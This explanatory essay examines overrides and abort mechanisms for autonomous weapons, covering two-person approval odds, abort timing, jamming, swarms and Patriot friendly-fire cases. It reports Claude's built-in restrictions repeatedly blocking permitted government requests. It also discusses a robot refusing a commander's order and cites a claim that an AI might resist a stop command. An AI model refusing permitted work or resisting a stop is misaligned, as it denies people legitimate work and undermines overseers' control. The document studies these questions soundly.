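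A permissive override removes much of this advantage. A commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack normally needs the cooperation of other people, any of whom may object. With an autonomous weapon and the two-person rule, the commander needs only one willing colleague. Without the override, the commander would have to find another weapon and someone prepared to use it.

This is the main reason Arkin and colleagues considered leaving out the permissive override. Without it, the system could "only err on the side of not firing". Failing to fire can also kill people, for instance if the weapon was supposed to protect a convoy, but the commander can often send a crewed aircraft, ask for artillery or move the convoy instead. The case for the override is strongest when no other weapon is within reach, the threat is immediate, and the radio link needed to send the override still works.

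A machine's refusal conflicts most sharply with a commander's order when there seem to be good reasons for both. Lin and colleagues imagine a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls. Its rules require it to minimise civilian casualties, so it refuses. The commander does not know about the children, and the order is legitimate as far as the commander can tell.

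Lin and his co-authors leave open whether the commander or the robot should prevail. They ask who would be responsible for what happened after a refusal, such as an attack by the insurgents who survived. They also point out that if armed forces accept refusals from robots, human soldiers may claim wider grounds for refusing orders, "for better or worse".

Part of this dilemma disappears if the robot reports the evidence for its refusal. The message "Refused: civilian casualties" is of little use to the commander, but an image that shows twelve small figures in the back room may be enough to make the commander withdraw the order. If the commander knows about the children and still orders the attack, the order is much harder to defend as a mistake. The commander might also have better information than the robot, such as a report that the children left an hour ago and that the sensor is picking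 up something else. Either way, the people involved should establish whether children are in the house before anyone considers lifting the rule that protects them.

That suggests a narrower override. Operators could correct facts, for example by entering that a building is no longer a school, and the governor would then recheck the strike against all its rules. Two officers could also lift a rule of engagement that their own force imposed, such as the boundary of a kill zone, if they had the authority to change it. Nobody could lift a prohibition that comes from the law of war.

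This would deal with most justified overrides, though not all. If an engineer has written a legal rule badly, correcting the facts will not unblock the strike. It also would not stop a dishonest operator from describing a hospital as a barracks. But the operator would have to enter that false statement under their own name, and an investigator could later compare it with the video. A claim that military necessity justified lifting the rule is harder to disprove.

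### Critics who reject the governor

Some critics object to the governor itself, so better override rules would not satisfy them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that any use of fully autonomous weapons is unethical, because someone has to be responsible for a possible war crime and it would be unjust to blame the commanding officer for the machine's choice. Arkin and colleagues reply that their records of who authorised each mission solve the problem. A permissive override meets Sparrow's test most easily, since two named people have ordered the strike. His objection applies to the strikes that the governor allows and nobody reviews.

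Noel Sharkey doubts that machines can tell fighters from civilians. In one of his examples, which Lin and colleagues repeat, a child points an ice cream cone at a robot on patrol in a city. If the robot mistakes the cone for a gun, the governor may allow it to shoot, because the rule against attacking civilians applies only to people the machine has recognised as civilians. A permissive override would not prevent this error. Only a stop override could help, if the operator noticed the mistake in time.

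Lin and colleagues observe that an instruction to minimise civilian casualties is too vague to program. The program may need to specify exactly whether a robot can kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians would also die, and the armed forces have no set number of civilian deaths they would accept. If an engineer chooses the number, commanders will disagree with some of the results and want to override them.

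Defenders of the governor reply that people make these mistakes too. Lin and his co-authors would accept deployment once extensive and realistic tests showed that robots made no more mistakes, on average, than a typical soldier. They think a frightened soldier might be more likely than a robot to shoot a child running towards them. But comparing averages can hide an important difference, because a soldier's error usually affects one incident, while every copy of a weapon has the same software fault.

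Arkin and colleagues suggest that their responsibility advisor might also work for remotely operated robots. A governor could similarly check shots that a human has chosen, which would give critics such as Sharkey both a human decision and an automatic safeguard. But it would still wrongly block some shots, and armed forces would still have to decide whether the person could override it.

### What happens to 100 refusals

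An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on error rates. Suppose a governor refuses 100 strikes, 90 rightly and 10 wrongly. An operator reviews each refusal and overrides 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones.

The operator overrides 80 per cent of the 10 wrong refusals, which is 8, and 10 per cent of the 90 correct ones, which is 9. So although the operator seems fairly competent, more than half of the strikes they force through are ones the governor correctly blocked, because correct refusals far outnumber wrong ones.

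Now suppose a second person with the same error rates must also approve, and the two judge independently. Both approve a wrongly refused strike with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives 6.4 good overrides on average. Both approve a rightly refused strike with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which gives 0.9 bad ones. Adding the second approver prevents nine-tenths of the bad overrides, but also one-fifth of the good ones.

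That result depends on independence. Two officers who watch the same blurred video, hear the same radio report and fear for the same soldiers will tend to make the same mistakes. If each approves with probability p and the correlation between their decisions is r, both approve with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always agree. The table uses the same correlation for right and wrong refusals.

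| Who has to approve | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Bad overrides as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 8.0 | 9.0 | 53% |
| Two people, correlation 0 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Two people, correlation 0.25 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 30% |
| Two people, correlation 0.5 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Two people, correlation 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 53% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second approver prevents about four bad overrides instead of eight, because once the first officer has wrongly approved a strike, the chance that the second will do so too is 55 per cent instead of 10 per cent. At a correlation of 1, the second approver prevents no bad overrides and only adds delay.

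Bad overrides may also matter more than good ones, since they can kill civilians, while a good override often only recovers a missed opportunity. With two independent approvers, the permissive override does more good than harm unless a bad override counts at least seven times as much as a good one. If the two approvers have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to about one and a half times. For a single operator it is below one, so the override does net harm even if good and bad overrides count equally.

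Armed forces could reduce the correlation by choosing a second approver from outside the operator's chain of command, such as a military lawyer at another headquarters. That person could use data from a different sensor and decide before hearing the operator's opinion. These steps would slow the override.

The case for overriding a governor also weakens as the governor improves. If only 2 of the 100 refusals were wrong, the single operator would make 1.6 good overrides and 9.8 bad ones. If 50 were wrong, there would be 40 good overrides and 5 bad ones. Good and bad overrides would be equal at about 11 wrong refusals. Operators may respond to a better governor by overriding it less often, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, may lead them to override it too rarely. A permissive override is therefore most useful when the governor is unreliable, but that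 unreliability is a reason not to deploy the weapon yet.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

So far the constraints have come from the law and from the force that uses the weapon. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, tried to keep constraints of its own in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history.

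American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

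At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label.

Anthropic's main argument about weapons was technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. The company said it based its limits on knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. It also considered the limits essential to its founding purpose, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

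The government's main argument was about authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the justice official Todd Blanche, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, objected to terms that would restrict it more than the law does. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also reported that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

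Such a call would have worked like a two-key rule in which a private company held the second key. Anthropic's staff would probably not have shared the officers' blind spots, so the two judgments would have been less correlated than an operator's and a superior's. But the staff would have had less information about the battle and no place in the chain of command, and a call in the middle of an attack might have taken too long. The government has a strong objection to a private company holding such a key.

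The argument is weaker against a limit that both sides agree on before the purchase. Commanders can plan around such a limit, and the department can buy from someone else if it finds the limit unacceptable. Anthropic's terms mostly worked this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the terms were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see how the department was using Claude, or alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The department did not need a technical override because nothing in the software enforced the contract.

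Claude's training can also make it refuse a request that the contract permits. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once prevented it from doing what government users asked. The California court examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem.

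"Any lawful use" also has a weakness as a standard, because it leaves every limit beyond the law to the department, which can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. A company's limits are no more democratic, and different suppliers might set different ones. A legislature could set limits for the department and all its suppliers that neither side could change alone.

The courts have considered the narrower question of how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that refuses its terms, and have reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude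 was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court permanently blocked the measures but left the department free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate label under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Two judges found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national security risk, and one dissented. As Stanciuc reports, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

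On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude and use suppliers that accept "any lawful use".

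## Stopping a weapon after it has been released

Once a weapon is on its way to a target, an abort succeeds only if the operator and the weapon complete every step in time:

notice + decide + transmit + take effect < T,

where each term on the left is a length of time, and T is the time left before the strike when the reason to stop it appears. T can be much shorter than the flight. If a bus pulls up beside the target five seconds before impact, the operator has five seconds, even if the missile has been in the air for an hour.

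### Two timing examples

Suppose a loitering munition dives 1,000 metres at 50 metres per second and hits the target after 20 seconds. An interceptor might cover 10 kilometres at 1,000 metres per second and arrive after 10 seconds. The table gives invented times for each step of an abort, for a problem that appears just as the dive or flight begins.

| Step | Loitering munition | Interceptor |
|---|---|---|
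| The operator notices the problem | 6 s | 6 s |
| The operator decides to abort | 5 s | 5 s |
| The command reaches the weapon | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| The weapon turns away or destroys itself | 4 s | 0.5 s |
| **Time needed** | **17 s** | **12 s** |
| **Time left before the strike** | **20 s** | **10 s** |

The abort command works only if the operator sends it at least six seconds before impact, while the loitering munition is still 300 metres or more from the target. This gives the operator a 14-second window. The operator takes 11 seconds, so the abort succeeds with three seconds to spare. If the bus instead arrives four seconds into the dive, the command comes one second too late.

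The abort command reaches the interceptor two seconds too late. A better radio would not help, because the operator takes 11 seconds to notice and decide, and the interceptor arrives in 10. The operator would have to react faster, or the interceptor would have to start farther away. Launched from 20 kilometres away, it would take 20 seconds to arrive, and the same operator could abort it with eight seconds to spare.

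Speed also makes it harder for a weapon to turn away. Its turning radius is v²/a, where v is its speed and a is its sideways acceleration. If the loitering munition can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, it can pull out of its dive within about 125 metres. At the same acceleration the interceptor would need 50 kilometres, and even at 30 times gravity it would need more than 3 kilometres. Self-destruction is often the only practical way to abort a very fast missile.

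The times in the table are averages, and operators will sometimes need longer. If the total time for the loitering munition follows a bell curve with a mean of 17 seconds and a standard deviation of 4, the abort succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would require a dive of almost 24 seconds, which means starting it about 180 metres higher. With the same spread, the interceptor's abort succeeds about 31 per cent of the time. Both results depend heavily on the time allowed for human attention, and 11 seconds may be too short.

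The last step depends on the weapon obeying the stop command. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that an AI system might resist a stop command that conflicts with its mission, but it supports this with an imagined scenario rather than a test.

The time to stop a released weapon can run out quickly. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 fighter from the aircraft carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed a second one. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw the disaster coming too late to prevent it. The Navy's investigation found the accident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. People could have corrected all of these before the launch.

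The second missile passed within perhaps 100 feet of the other jet. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* reported that the Navy was investigating whether someone had shut off the missile's guidance. If so, the abort may have saved the jet's crew.

### Which weapons an operator can call back

Whether operators can stop a weapon after release depends mainly on whether it can receive commands and how long it takes to reach the target.

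A close-in gun such as Phalanx allows the least control after firing, because its operator can only cut the burst short. Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second, so it can fire about 150 more rounds if the operator takes two seconds to stop it.

Most fire-and-forget missiles also cannot be recalled, because they steer themselves to the target without further commands. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes an extreme case. The American CBU-105 bomb flies to a group of vehicles that people have chosen and releases 40 small munitions over it, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. The US military used the bomb in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If someone noticed a bus among the tanks after the bomb had opened, the 40 munitions would already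 be falling.

A weapon that can't be aborted is more dangerous when it also searches a wide area. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy introduced in the early 1980s, flew towards a ship's estimated position and then searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. The Navy never used the missile in combat and later withdrew it.

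The US military developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but as CNAS explains, Pentagon leaders never put it into service because they worried it might attack the wrong target, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link would have let the weapon get an operator's approval before continuing, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

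Some interceptors can be aborted after launch. In June 2017 the US Navy tested one, the SM-3 Block IIA, against a ballistic missile target. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) reports that a sailor managing the data link mistakenly marked the target as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself. The mechanism worked as designed, but in a real attack the mistake would have let the incoming missile continue. Operators can also quickly retake control of Patriot and Aegis, the American air defence systems that can fire interceptors by themselves under supervision. This prevents further launches but does not by itself stop an interceptor already in flight.

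Cruise missiles give an operator more time. One that flies 500 kilometres at 250 metres per second is in the air for about 33 minutes. Later versions of the American Tomahawk have a satellite link that lets operators divert them from the original target to a different one. The operator still needs a way, such as a drone watching the target, to learn that something there has changed.

A loitering munition with a camera and a radio can send its operator video as it flies. The operator of the American Switchblade watches this video and can call off the attack, even during the final approach. The Switchblade isn't an autonomous weapon, since its operator picks the target, but engineers could give an autonomous one the same command. The operator could then stop it during its search as well as its dive.

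| Weapon | Can an operator stop it after release? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | Only by ending the burst | Nobody can recall the rounds already fired |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Usually not | It receives no commands |
| Interceptor with a data link | Sometimes, by making it destroy itself | The flight may last only seconds |
| Cruise missile with a data link | Yes, for most of a long flight | The operator may not see the target |
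| Loitering munition with video and a radio | Yes, during the search and part of the dive | The enemy may jam the link |
| Mine with a self-destruct timer | No | The timer runs regardless of what happens around it |

### Mines with timers

Mines stay dangerous longer than any other weapon in the table, and armies usually cannot switch them off remotely. A timer limits the danger without a command. The 1996 version of the UN protocol on mines requires timers on antipersonnel mines, which are set off by a person, if an army scatters them from a distance or lays them outside fenced, guarded and marked areas. Georgetown University's *Amended Protocol II* gives the treaty's definition of scattered mines, which includes those delivered by artillery or dropped from aircraft.

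According to the explanatory notes to a 2003 Polish law, published by INFORLEX, the limits require at least 90 per cent of the mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must disarm nearly all the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered can still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may still be intact after a month and up to ten may still be active after four months. The other intact mines may still contain explosive even though they no longer explode when stepped on.

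The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996) has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties. The separate Ottawa treaty bans antipersonnel mines outright for the countries that have joined it.

A timer that disables mines after a set period cannot be jammed by an enemy and needs no operator once it is set. But it cannot respond to events. If a ceasefire begins on the second day of a 30-day setting, the mines can go on killing people for another four weeks. On an autonomous weapon that searches for targets, a timer would limit how long a mistake could continue, but would not prevent one in the first minutes.

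Strict limits on place and target can partly make up for the lack of a way to abort. CAPTOR, an American naval mine from 1979, lay anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of an enemy submarine. It did not attack ships on the surface, and friendly submarine crews knew which areas to avoid. CNAS considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low for those reasons, even though the mine needed no human input after activation. Few places on land are as free of civilians as deep water.

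### Why jamming encourages autonomy

An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer make out the signal. A remotely piloted drone then loses contact with its pilot. Engineers can replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable, which unrolls behind the drone and is not affected by radio noise. But the cable adds weight, and the Institute for the Study of War reports an assessment that adding one to a Russian drone would reduce its range and warhead size.

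Engineers can let the drone finish the attack by itself. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that both Russia and Ukraine were already using AI for what soldiers call the "last mile". A remote pilot picks the target, and the software steers the drone through the final stage of the attack. If a jammer covers the last kilometre and the drone flies at 50 metres per second, nobody can abort the attack during the last 20 seconds, even if a bus arrives.

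A fully autonomous drone also selects the target and may not need a link at any point. It removes the need to risk a pilot near the front, where, as Kramer observes, drone pilots have become prime targets. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes a Russian drone called the V2U that flies through jammed areas and selects its own targets. Ukraine has been more cautious about handing the final decision to drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes significant progress towards partial autonomy but says human oversight is still critical when a drone engages a target.

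Jamming makes autonomy most attractive where a supervisor's commands are least likely to get through. An armed force might promise when it introduces an autonomous drone that operators can always stop it, and then use it mainly where jamming prevents them from doing so.

An abort command is easier to protect from jamming than a video link because it contains so little information. For a given signal strength and bandwidth, the noise a link can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to its data rate. A command channel that carries 100 bits per second could therefore withstand about 20,000 times as much jamming power as a video link that carries two million. The drone also only has to receive the command, so it doesn't have to reveal its position by transmitting. However, the command would need a secure code to prevent the enemy from sending it too.

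A channel like this would let a commander stop a weapon after learning of a ceasefire, or after another aircraft reported civilians near the target. But an operator who has lost the video would not know about a bus that appeared only on the weapon's camera. Protecting the command shortens the "transmit" step but does not help the operator with the "notice" step.

### Two attacks without a link

Two attacks from the war in Ukraine show what happens when nobody can send an abort.

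In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had tested ten fully autonomous quadcopters against Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. In what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked without human input.

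The operators could not even watch the attack. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If his account is right, these were fully autonomous weapons, because people set only an area and the drones chose whom to attack in it. It would also mean that nobody could call them off after the link was cut.

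The evidence is thin because it rests on the word of one man in the drone business, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine bans AI in the final stage of an attack and does not field such weapons. The later flight could show who was dead, but not what each drone had detected or whether it had misidentified anything. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings for investigators.

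The second attack left more evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer reports that Ukrainian military officials and drone experts concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and, once near it, to select its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way and exploded.

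Ukrainian investigators based their conclusions about this and similar drones on the wreckage. The drones had no antennas, so they could not have received a command by radio. Each carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer from the July attack held unencrypted data, in which investigators found terrain images that the drone used to navigate and code that showed which types of target it could recognise, including propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed from photographs of recovered drones that the computers were its products, and said it does not sell them in Russia.

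There is therefore strong evidence that nobody could stop the drone, but whether it was an autonomous weapon is less clear than the headlines suggest. Under the UN expert group's working definition, a weapon is not autonomous if people have determined the specific group of targets. The operators chose one gas station, and the tanks there might count as such a group. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues instead that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. In the Bakhmut test, by contrast, the operators seem to have chosen no specific targets.

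The deaths in Zaporizhzhia also resulted from a navigation failure, not a decision to attack the three people. A pilot with a video link might have seen the wall and steered around it. It's less certain that a Russian pilot would have called off the attack, since local officials told the Times that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as gas pumps.

### What a weapon does when it loses contact

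If a weapon has a link to its operator, its designers must decide what it should do when the link fails. They might make it continue, return, wait or destroy itself.

| Lost-link default | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | The enemy cannot protect a target by jamming | Nobody can stop a mistaken strike |
| Return to a set place | The strike does not happen, and the weapon survives | The enemy can protect a target by jamming, and may follow the weapon home |
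| Wait in the air | The operator can resume or cancel if the link comes back | The weapon may run out of fuel or be an easy target |
| Self-destruct | The strike does not happen, and the enemy cannot capture a working weapon | Debris may hurt people below, and the weapon is lost |

The best choice can change during an attack. A loitering munition that is still searching can wait, but halfway through a dive it must either pull up or carry on, and in the last few seconds it may be unable to pull up. A naval gun defending a ship against incoming missiles could reasonably continue firing, because stopping by mistake might be fatal, but a munition searching for vehicles near a town should probably hold fire.

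All of these defaults except "continue" make the weapon abort automatically when it loses its connection. Engineers can build on this by designing the operator's console to send a short signal at regular intervals and the weapon to stop its attack when the signals stop. An operator could then abort by switching off the signal, and jamming would also cause an abort instead of preventing one.

It is difficult to decide how long the signal must be silent before the weapon aborts. Suppose the console sends a signal every half-second, and each one has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost to noise. A 20-second dive involves 40 signals. If the weapon aborts after a single missed signal, only about 1.5 per cent of dives will reach the target. If it waits for four missed signals in a row, noise alone cancels only about one dive in 300, but the weapon then needs up to two seconds to react,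 about as long as the loitering munition's command took to arrive in the earlier example.

### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

A weapon that stops attacking when its link fails also needs a rule for when it may start again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed one in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He treats a weapon's permissions as a list of things its software may do without new human input, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it. His rule is that this list should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

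Oktenli warns that an enemy can exploit a weapon that regains permission to attack as soon as conditions improve. Suppose a jammer transmits for one second and then pauses for four. The weapon loses permission for one second and regains it for the next four. The enemy can then influence when the weapon may attack, for instance by pausing the jammer when a decoy is in view. Even without an enemy, a weak signal could make the weapon repeatedly lose and regain permission, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". A thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

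He proposes four steps for designers and testers:

1. They specify what must be true before the weapon may perform each type of action, such as a healthy sensor or an accurate position.
2. They make it lose a permission at once when a required condition fails, and regain it only after lasting good evidence, independent confirmation or a new command from the operator.
3. They tie each permission to the evidence that justified it, so that it expires if the target track or the software version changes.
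4. They attack the recovery rule in tests, for example with short bursts of jamming, and record what the weapon may do at each moment.

The waiting time would vary. The defences of a ship under heavy attack might need to recover within moments, while a loitering munition near civilians should take longer.

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy could jam continuously to create a safe area. He replies that leaving a jammed weapon with full permission would not defeat the jamming and would only let the weapon attack on poor evidence. He would let it keep the abilities that its remaining evidence supports, which might include navigating, following a target, returning to a set place, and attacking some types of target if several of its own sensors agreed.

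This answer only partly meets the objection, because a vehicle is still safe for the moment if the weapon can track it but not attack it. Slow recovery may also reduce the amount of jamming needed. If the weapon needs ten seconds without jamming before it can attack, a jammer that transmits for one second in five can block attacks indefinitely, while a simpler rule that blocked attacks only during jamming would allow them most of the time. A fresh command from the operator could restore permission sooner, but only if the link works long enough to deliver it. Armed forces would have to accept some missed targets in return for fewer strikes on bad evidence. Tests would be needed to estimate how many targets they would miss, since the Modern War Institute article presents a design principle without experimental results.

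Whatever rule designers choose, a recovered link should not cancel a stop that the operator sent before the jamming began.

### Stopping a swarm

A swarm is a group of weapons that coordinate while they carry out a task. The person in charge may never direct its members individually. The journalists Harter and Whittell describe an American exercise at Fort Benning in which one person with a laptop assigned objectives to a swarm of drones. The drones took off on human orders, then manoeuvred and attacked without further direction.

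An operator who wants to stop only the mistaken attacks has to review each one. Suppose ten loitering munitions begin the 20-second dive at the same moment, and the operator needs 11 seconds to examine each one and decide whether to abort. The abort window is 14 seconds, so the operator can review only one of the ten. If the dives came one after another, the operator could keep up with about five a minute. Small Wars Journal reports that a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones is under development in Ukraine, with humans needed only for the last step. Reviewing 64 attacks at 11 seconds each would take almost 12 minutes.

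More operators would help, but they would have to agree on who watches which drone, and a large enough team would remove much of the staff savings that make swarms attractive. Software could also pick out doubtful attacks for review, but it would miss those where the sensors gave wrong readings with high confidence.

The remaining option is a group-wide stop, a single command that halts every member. It takes no longer to send than an abort for one munition, but it also cancels the attacks that should go ahead. In the off-switch example, a good strike was worth +10 and a strike that hit a bus −50. If nine of ten munitions are diving at military vehicles and one at a vehicle beside a bus, letting all ten continue is worth 90 − 50 = 40, stopping all ten is worth 0, and stopping only the bad one would be worth 90. With these numbers, a group-wide stop is better than letting every strike continue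 only when more than one strike in six is bad. The legal duty to call off an unlawful attack doesn't depend on this calculation, so an operator with no finer control may still have to stop them all.

Stopping weapons after release is a smaller setback if they can climb away, wait and attack again than if they are defending something. Stopping all 64 interceptors in a group, for example, might save one friendly aircraft but leave a city open to the drones they were chasing.

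The command also has to reach every member of a group. If each of ten drones independently has a 90 per cent chance of receiving it, all ten will receive it only about 35 per cent of the time. In a group of 64, about six drones on average would miss it. Sending it three times raises the chance that all 64 receive it to about 94 per cent, as long as each transmission fails independently. Jamming can block all three transmissions, so their failures would not be independent. Drones that pass messages to one another could relay the command, but some do not use radio at all. Bondar reports that V2U drones coordinate using visual markings, which would not by themselves give an operator a way to reach them.

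Designers could make the stop more selective by applying it to a place instead of a weapon. The operator would mark a circle around the bus on a map, and every drone would cancel any attack inside it. One command would protect the bus without halting strikes elsewhere, and the operator would not have to know which drone was diving at it. Each drone would still need a working receiver and an accurate estimate of its position. If jamming had put a drone's navigation off by 200 metres, the drone might place the bus outside a circle 100 metres wide and continue its attack.

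## Whether human supervisors use the override in time

To stop a wrong attack, an operator has to be watching, notice that something is wrong, doubt what the machine reports, decide to intervene and send the command. In the timing examples for released weapons, the operator was assumed to notice the problem and decide to intervene within 11 seconds. Real operators sometimes fail to doubt the machine at all, however much time they have.

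The best evidence comes from air defence, where armed forces have used supervised weapons for decades and inquiries have examined the worst mistakes in detail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, although people could have prevented both shots.

### Why operators miss a mistake

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Patriot and similar systems. After the war, an American general asked how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert through long, uneventful periods.

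Real threats were rare in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas in 30 days, with about 60 Patriot batteries deployed. That is roughly one missile for every 200 days a battery spent on watch. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions over the same period. If Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

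An operator who notices the alarm still has to question it, and automation bias makes that less likely. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an organisational culture of "trusting the system without question", which encouraged this bias. American Patriot units fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so a crew that always agreed with the system would usually have been right, which makes the habit hard to break.

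Operators also lose skills they seldom use. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that people who have handed a task to a machine take longer to detect a problem and to take back control. Simulators are of limited help because it is difficult to train for the extreme situations in which the operator has to step in.

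### The Tornado

A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They received no answer and fired in self-defence.

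Patriot's software already counted a missing IFF answer as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the query was not a separate check on the software's conclusion. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. That fault misled both the software and the people checking it. A second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used might have revealed the mistake, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.

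The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because it covered models used worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

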